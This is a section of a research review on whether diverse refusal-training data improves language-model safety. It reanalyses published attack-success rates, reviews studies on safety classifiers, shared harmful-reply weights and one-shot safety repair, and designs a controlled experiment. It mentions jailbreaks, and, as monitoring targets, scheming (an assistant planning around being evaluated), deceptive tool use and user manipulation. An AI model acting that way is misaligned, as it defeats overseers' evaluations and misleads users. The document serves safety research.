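The benefit of breadth may level off. Suppose refusals improve as a set grows from two harm categories to ten and hardly change after that. Comparing two categories with 14 would then show a clear advantage for breadth, but the difference between 35 and 45 effective categories would not predict safety. A score can also count variety that is useless for training, as it did in one of Lee and colleagues' searches.

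### A check on six published sets

Wu and colleagues published diversity scores for six earlier sets, along with the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B after training on 3,000 requests from each. They did not correlate the two, so the correlations below are new, calculated from their figures. Entropy is in bits, so 2 raised to the entropy gives the effective number of categories out of 100.

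| Training set | Category entropy | Effective categories | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | 5.08 | 34 | 1% | 29% |
| AART | 5.19 | 37 | 2% | 34% |
| SafeRLHF | 5.25 | 38 | 4% | 47% |
| WildJailbreak | 5.49 | 45 | 9% | 21% |
| Crowdworker attacks | 5.51 | 46 | 7% | 69% |
| WildChat | 5.56 | 47 | 7% | 26% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree:

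$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where d_i is the difference between a set's rank on entropy and its rank on ASR, and n is the number of sets. A developer would hope for a value near −1, with ASR falling as diversity rises. For EdgeBench, the squared differences add up to 38, so ρ is 1 − 228/210, or about −0.1. For HarmBench, where two sets tie, it is about +0.8.

On HarmBench, the sets that covered harms more evenly left the model less safe, and on EdgeBench entropy barely predicted safety. This ASR counts only the most harmful replies, but that doesn't explain these results. Wu and colleagues also report the share of replies that don't open with a refusal, and entropy's correlation with that share is +0.8 on HarmBench and −0.2 on EdgeBench.

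These figures are too weak to show that diversity does harm. With six sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The sets also range only from 34 to 47 effective categories, so the comparison can't show what would happen with a set that has far fewer.

The sets differ in other ways too. Only AART, AttaQ, WildJailbreak and WildChat have replies from the same pipeline. Across those four alone, the correlation stays at +0.8 on HarmBench but becomes −0.6 on EdgeBench.

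The form of the requests could explain this split. Of the four sets, the two with the highest entropy are WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests, and WildChat, which probably does too. Training on disguised requests would help on EdgeBench, where the requests are disguised, but not on HarmBench, where they are plain, even if category entropy had no effect.

Adding TRIDENT as a seventh point changes the correlations to +0.4 on HarmBench and −0.4 on EdgeBench. That addition is questionable because the published entropy describes TRIDENT-Core, while the model was trained on TRIDENT-Edge. But correlations that change this much when one dataset is added can't support a firm conclusion.

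WildJailbreak and the crowdworker attacks differ by less than one effective category, yet ASR on EdgeBench was 21% after training on one and 69% after training on the other. Category entropy did not reflect whatever caused this gap.

The results differ for other diversity measures. The next table uses two more of Wu and colleagues' scores and four more of their tests. It reverses Self-BLEU so that a higher rank always means more diversity and a negative correlation means more diverse sets gave safer models.

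| Diversity measure | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | AdvBench, disguised | XSTest, disguised | EdgeBench | SC-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category entropy | +0.81 | +0.70 | +0.54 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Self-BLEU, reversed | +0.76 | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.19 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Cluster inertia | +0.26 | −0.55 | −0.83 | −0.78 | −0.54 | −0.71 |

Cluster inertia reflects how much requests differ in meaning from their neighbours, and its correlation has the hoped-for sign on five of the six tests. Adopting it on that basis would be premature, because none of the 18 correlations reaches 0.89, and when three measures are tried on six tests, a few results will probably look good by chance.

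The result also depends heavily on the crowdworker attacks, which have the lowest inertia but may have done badly because of their replies. Without them, the correlations with inertia on StrongREJECT and EdgeBench shrink to about −0.2.

### Mathematics sets with controlled diversity

A better experiment would deliberately vary only diversity. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They chose between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems in GSM8K, a public collection, as seeds, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite each seed enough times to make seven sets of about the same size.

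GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so the narrowest set contains roughly 1,000 versions of each of seven problems, and the broadest contains about nine versions of each of 747 problems. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, on each set and tested it on GSM8K's separate test problems.

Their diversity score compares a set with a reference set that covers the whole subject. In simplified notation,

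$$D = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{W-N}{\kappa}\Big).$$

W is the smallest average distance that the set's embeddings would have to move to reproduce the reference distribution. N is the average distance from each item in the set to its nearest neighbour in the reference, and κ is the average distance between two random reference items. A set loses points if it leaves part of the reference uncovered. A set that differs slightly from the reference everywhere loses few points, because the difference raises both W and N. A separate fidelity score, exp(−N/κ), measures this difference.

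Suppose half the requests in a reference set are about burglary and half are about forgery. All requests on the same subject are at one point, and the two points are a distance of 1 apart. A set with only burglary requests has N = 0, because every request is at a reference point. Half of its requests would have to move to the forgery point to match the reference, so W is 0.5. κ is also 0.5, so D is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A set with 80% burglary and 20% forgery has a D of about 0.55, and an even split has a D of 1.

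Across the seven mathematics sets, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the trained model's accuracy. Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Standard clustering programs could not separate the problems into clear groups, so a count of clusters might have missed the differences that this score detected.

Wang and colleagues show that a diversity score can track training results when dataset size, generator and task stay the same. Three features of their experiment make this finding harder to apply to safety datasets.

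The broadest set had a hundred times as many seeds as the narrowest. Any score that increased with the number of seeds would have ranked the seven sets in the same order, so the correlation doesn't show that the score can distinguish sets of similar breadth. The six safety sets were much closer together.

The reference also came from the same collection as the test. GPT-4.1 produced it by rewriting every GSM8K training problem once, so the score measured how well each set covered the kinds of problem in the test. A developer could similarly use a full coverage grid as the reference. The score would then measure how well a set covers the planned harms, but the aim is for the model to refuse requests that may not be in the plan.

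Finally, problems about discounts, speeds and shared costs take different steps to solve, so each new kind of problem may teach a model something. Refusal, by contrast, is much the same behaviour for every harm, so a model may need fewer kinds of example to learn when to refuse.

### Safety classifiers on failures they have not seen

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unfamiliar cases more directly, though with safety classifiers rather than models that refuse. Existing classifiers were trained on large safety datasets, which makes it hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, and deception about using software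 tools.

They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. A classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind but only 38.8% on average across the seven new kinds. Among the new kinds, it caught 82.7% of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, 46.3% of jailbreaks, and none of the insecure code.

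The researchers added some of the omitted failures to the training set to test whether more varied data would help. Training on one kind of failure sometimes improved results on another, partly because the two were similar. For example, training on either of the two sets about deceptive tool use improved results on the other. Better results on a seventh kind of failure after adding six others might therefore only mean that one of the six resembled it.

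They separated these explanations by comparing two arrangements. For scheming, in which an assistant notices that it is being evaluated and plans around it, the comparison works like this:

- **Union:** Six classifiers each train on the original data plus one of the other six failures. A scheming conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it.
- **All but one:** A single classifier trains on the original data plus all six of the other failures.

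Both arrangements benefit if one of the six failures resembles scheming. If the single classifier catches clearly more, it has learned something from the combination of different failures that no single addition taught.

The single classifier did much better on scheming and hidden tool use. The two arrangements caught similar shares of most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data can help with some unseen failures but that the effect isn't robust.

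The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single classifier. Each of the six classifiers in the union may flag 1% of harmless conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single classifier may flag only 1%. At equal false-alarm rates, varied data might have looked better. But the single classifier also trained on more unsafe examples than any of the six, which could have helped it regardless of their variety.

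For a refusal set, this result is a reason to report results for each held-out harm separately. Greater diversity could greatly improve refusal of one new kind of request without improving refusal of another, and an average would hide the difference.

### Why covering more harms may add less than expected

Fraud, malware and harassment may be separate categories in a list of harms, but a model may handle them with much of the same internal processing. If so, training on a few categories would also affect how the model responds to the others, and each further category would make less difference.

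Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such machinery by setting individual weights in a model to zero. They collected harmful replies from a version of the model that no longer refused. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely the model would be to produce those replies without it. They then excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks and zeroed the remaining weights that mattered most for the harmful replies.

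Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful replies, even when the researchers used jailbreaks to prevent refusal. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Most other abilities changed little, although the model followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

They repeated this with one harm category at a time, leaving out examples that also belonged to the category used for testing. Weights identified from malware requests also supported harmful replies about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and nearly every other pairing gave a similar result. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with one another but barely with a set for answering trivia questions.

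This supports the idea of shared machinery, but only for producing harmful replies, not for deciding whether to refuse. Orgad and colleagues found that they could damage the ability to produce harmful replies while leaving refusal intact, and vice versa. Their experiment therefore makes it more plausible that refusal also generalizes across harms, but doesn't show that it does.

The shared weights were also easier to isolate in models that had already had safety training. When the researchers disabled refusal in OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning, they could not separate these weights from ordinary abilities. They could after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. A model at the start of its safety training may therefore not be organised as these results describe.

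Two related papers study refusal itself. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made Llama-2-7B-Chat unsafe by training it on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 95.2%. They then trained it for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, and tested it again.

| The single safety example | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
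| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud or deception | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |
| General request, three versions | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% |

The three general requests are for help getting past safeguards and don't name a particular crime. They all did at least as well as the best of the 11 category-specific examples tested, seven of which appear in the table. But even the least effective example, about malware, removed most of the harmful answers on a test covering many kinds of harm.

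The researchers explain this by examining how each example changes the model's weights during training. In four models, they compared the change from one general example with the average change from 256 examples across 11 categories. The main directions of the two changes overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means they coincide. Different safety examples therefore seem to push the model in much the same direction.

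Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used the same property to prevent damage instead of repairing it. During ordinary fine-tuning, their method removes any part of an update that would work against refusal. They tested three ways of estimating the direction of refusal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a general safety example, a category-specific one, or a batch of 64 from many categories.

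The general example worked about as well as the batch in every harm category. A category-specific example nearly eliminated harmful answers in its own category in most cases, but didn't always work as well in others. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on two categories and tested it on 14. The choice of training categories can therefore matter as much as the number.

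These results do not mean that one example can replace a training set, because all the models had already learned to refuse before the researchers damaged or protected them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Mistral 7B originally had an ASR of 23.6%, which rose to 98.5% after harmful training and fell to 16.4% after the repair. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 12.1%, 98.8% and 10.0%. The single example brought both models slightly below their original ASR, but it didn't teach them to refuse most of the requests they had answered before the damage.

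The two papers also don't measure whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores on general knowledge and conversation stayed almost unchanged, which makes blanket refusal unlikely but doesn't rule out this kind of over-refusal. The two teams overlap heavily, so the second paper is not an independent confirmation of the first.

If the account is right, it could explain why evenly spread coverage added so little in the experiment by Pham and colleagues, and why training Qwen3-8B only on political requests reduced its unsafe replies about other harms. The political result is weaker evidence, because over-refusal could also explain it. A model that refuses requests about many harms can still comply when the form of a request changes, since simple jailbreaks still work on safety-trained models.

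### Testing whether a score works for one's own set

A developer who only needs to choose between two sets can train the target model on each separately and compare the refusals directly. Testing whether a diversity score predicts refusal takes more work because it requires many sets with different scores. To be statistically significant, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 with ten sets or 0.89 with six.

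Suppose the taxonomy has 14 harm categories. The developer sets four aside for testing and builds ten training sets from the rest. The narrowest covers one category, the next covers two, and so on up to ten. Each set has 1,000 harmful requests, and the same model writes all the replies. The developer calculates the diversity scores before any training, so the results can't influence the choice of measure.

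#### Matching the sets

The prompt sets have to match in difficulty as well as size. A simple rule is that, before training, the target model must have given harmful answers to the same share of each set, say half. A closer match would also compare the probability the target model gives to the opening of a refusal.

Each set should include harmless requests that resemble its own harmful ones, written in the same way and included in the same proportion across sets. If every set used the same harmless requests, they would resemble the harmful ones more in some sets than in others, and over-refusal would differ for that reason.

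Each repetition should use different categories in the narrow sets, because some categories may teach refusal much better than others, just as some single examples did in *Safety at One Shot*. If the narrowest set happened to use an unusually effective category, a developer could conclude that breadth has no value.

#### Holding out categories and a generator

No request from the four test categories should appear in any training set, even under another label. For example, a request to forge a prescription might be labelled as fraud in the training data when drug offences are supposed to be a new category in the test. Feng and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap by having a language model look for the defining feature of each test failure in samples of the training data. It usually found the feature in fewer than 1% of them, and most of those matches were the model's mistakes. A person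 should read any matches, because even a few could spoil the test.

The developer should also hold out a generator, meaning that another model, which wrote none of the training requests, writes part of the test. Crossing categories with generators gives four groups of test requests:

| | Same generator as in training | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Categories used in training | Shows whether training worked at all | Shows whether refusals depend on the generator's style |
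| Held-out categories | Shows whether refusals reach new harms in a familiar style | Shows whether refusals reach new harms in an unfamiliar style |

The group at the bottom right is closest to real use, and a diversity score should predict ASR there. Human-written requests in the held-out categories would be an even better test, if the developer can get enough of them.

Some held-out categories will be easier than others because they resemble a training category, as fraud resembles forgery. The developer can reduce this problem by repeating the experiment with a different set of four categories held out, and by reporting the result for each category as well as the average.

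#### Repeating the training

As in the experiment by Pham and colleagues, ASR can vary by several points between repetitions. If the standard deviation is 3 points and the developer trains five models on each set, the difference between two sets' averages has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points.}$$

A gap of 5 points would then be barely large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs, and a gap of 2 points would be too small. Training on each of ten sets five times takes 50 runs, or about 38 hours on eight GPUs at the training speed reported for STAR-1.

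#### Measuring over-refusal

A model could learn to refuse anything unusual, so the harmless test requests should include unfamiliar ones, such as ordinary questions in a language or format that the training set lacks. They should also include requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest.

Feng and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they combined their classifier with a detector for conversations unlike its training data. The combination caught more unsafe conversations of new kinds, but it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's data reduced that rate to 7.6%. Refusal training works differently, but a similar fault there would not show up in ASR alone.

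If over-refusal changes along with ASR, the developer can compare versions of the models that over-refuse about equally, for example by retraining them with a different share of harmless requests.

#### How many test requests

The number of test requests depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For two models tested on separate requests, a standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

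where p₁ and p₂ are the two attack success rates and n is the number of requests for each model. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% then takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16+0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 900.$$

Other differences need very different numbers:

| Fall in ASR | Requests per model |
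|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 20% to 15% | about 900 |
| 5% to 3% | about 1,500 |
| 20% to 18% | about 6,000 |

Many public tests are too small to detect modest differences reliably. HEx-PHI has 330 requests, and the version of StrongREJECT used by Nguyen and colleagues has 420. Either could detect a fall from 20% to 10%, but would often miss one from 20% to 15%. If the developer splits 900 requests evenly across four held-out categories, each category gets 225, which is enough to detect only falls of roughly 10 points or more in that category.

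Giving both models the same requests usually lowers the number of requests needed, because only those on which the models differ affect the comparison. Suppose 8% of requests draw a harmful answer from the first model alone, 3% from the second alone, and 12% from both. The rates are still 20% and 15%, but about 340 requests are enough. The developer can't know these shares beforehand, so planning for 900 is safer.

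Repetition in the test set has the opposite effect. If the 900 requests consist of three versions of each of 300 ideas, and results for versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 450 independent requests. The test set therefore needs the same check for near-duplicates as the training set.

Errors by the safety classifier that judges the replies also raise the number of requests needed. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, true harmful-answer rates of 20% and 15% are measured as 22% and about 18%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.25, and detecting it takes about 1,400 requests per model. Using a better classifier, or having people check the doubtful replies, may take less work than writing another 500 requests.

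These sample sizes account only for random variation in which test requests the developer uses. They don't replace repeated training runs, because even 10,000 test requests would measure only one model, trained on one random draw of the training set.
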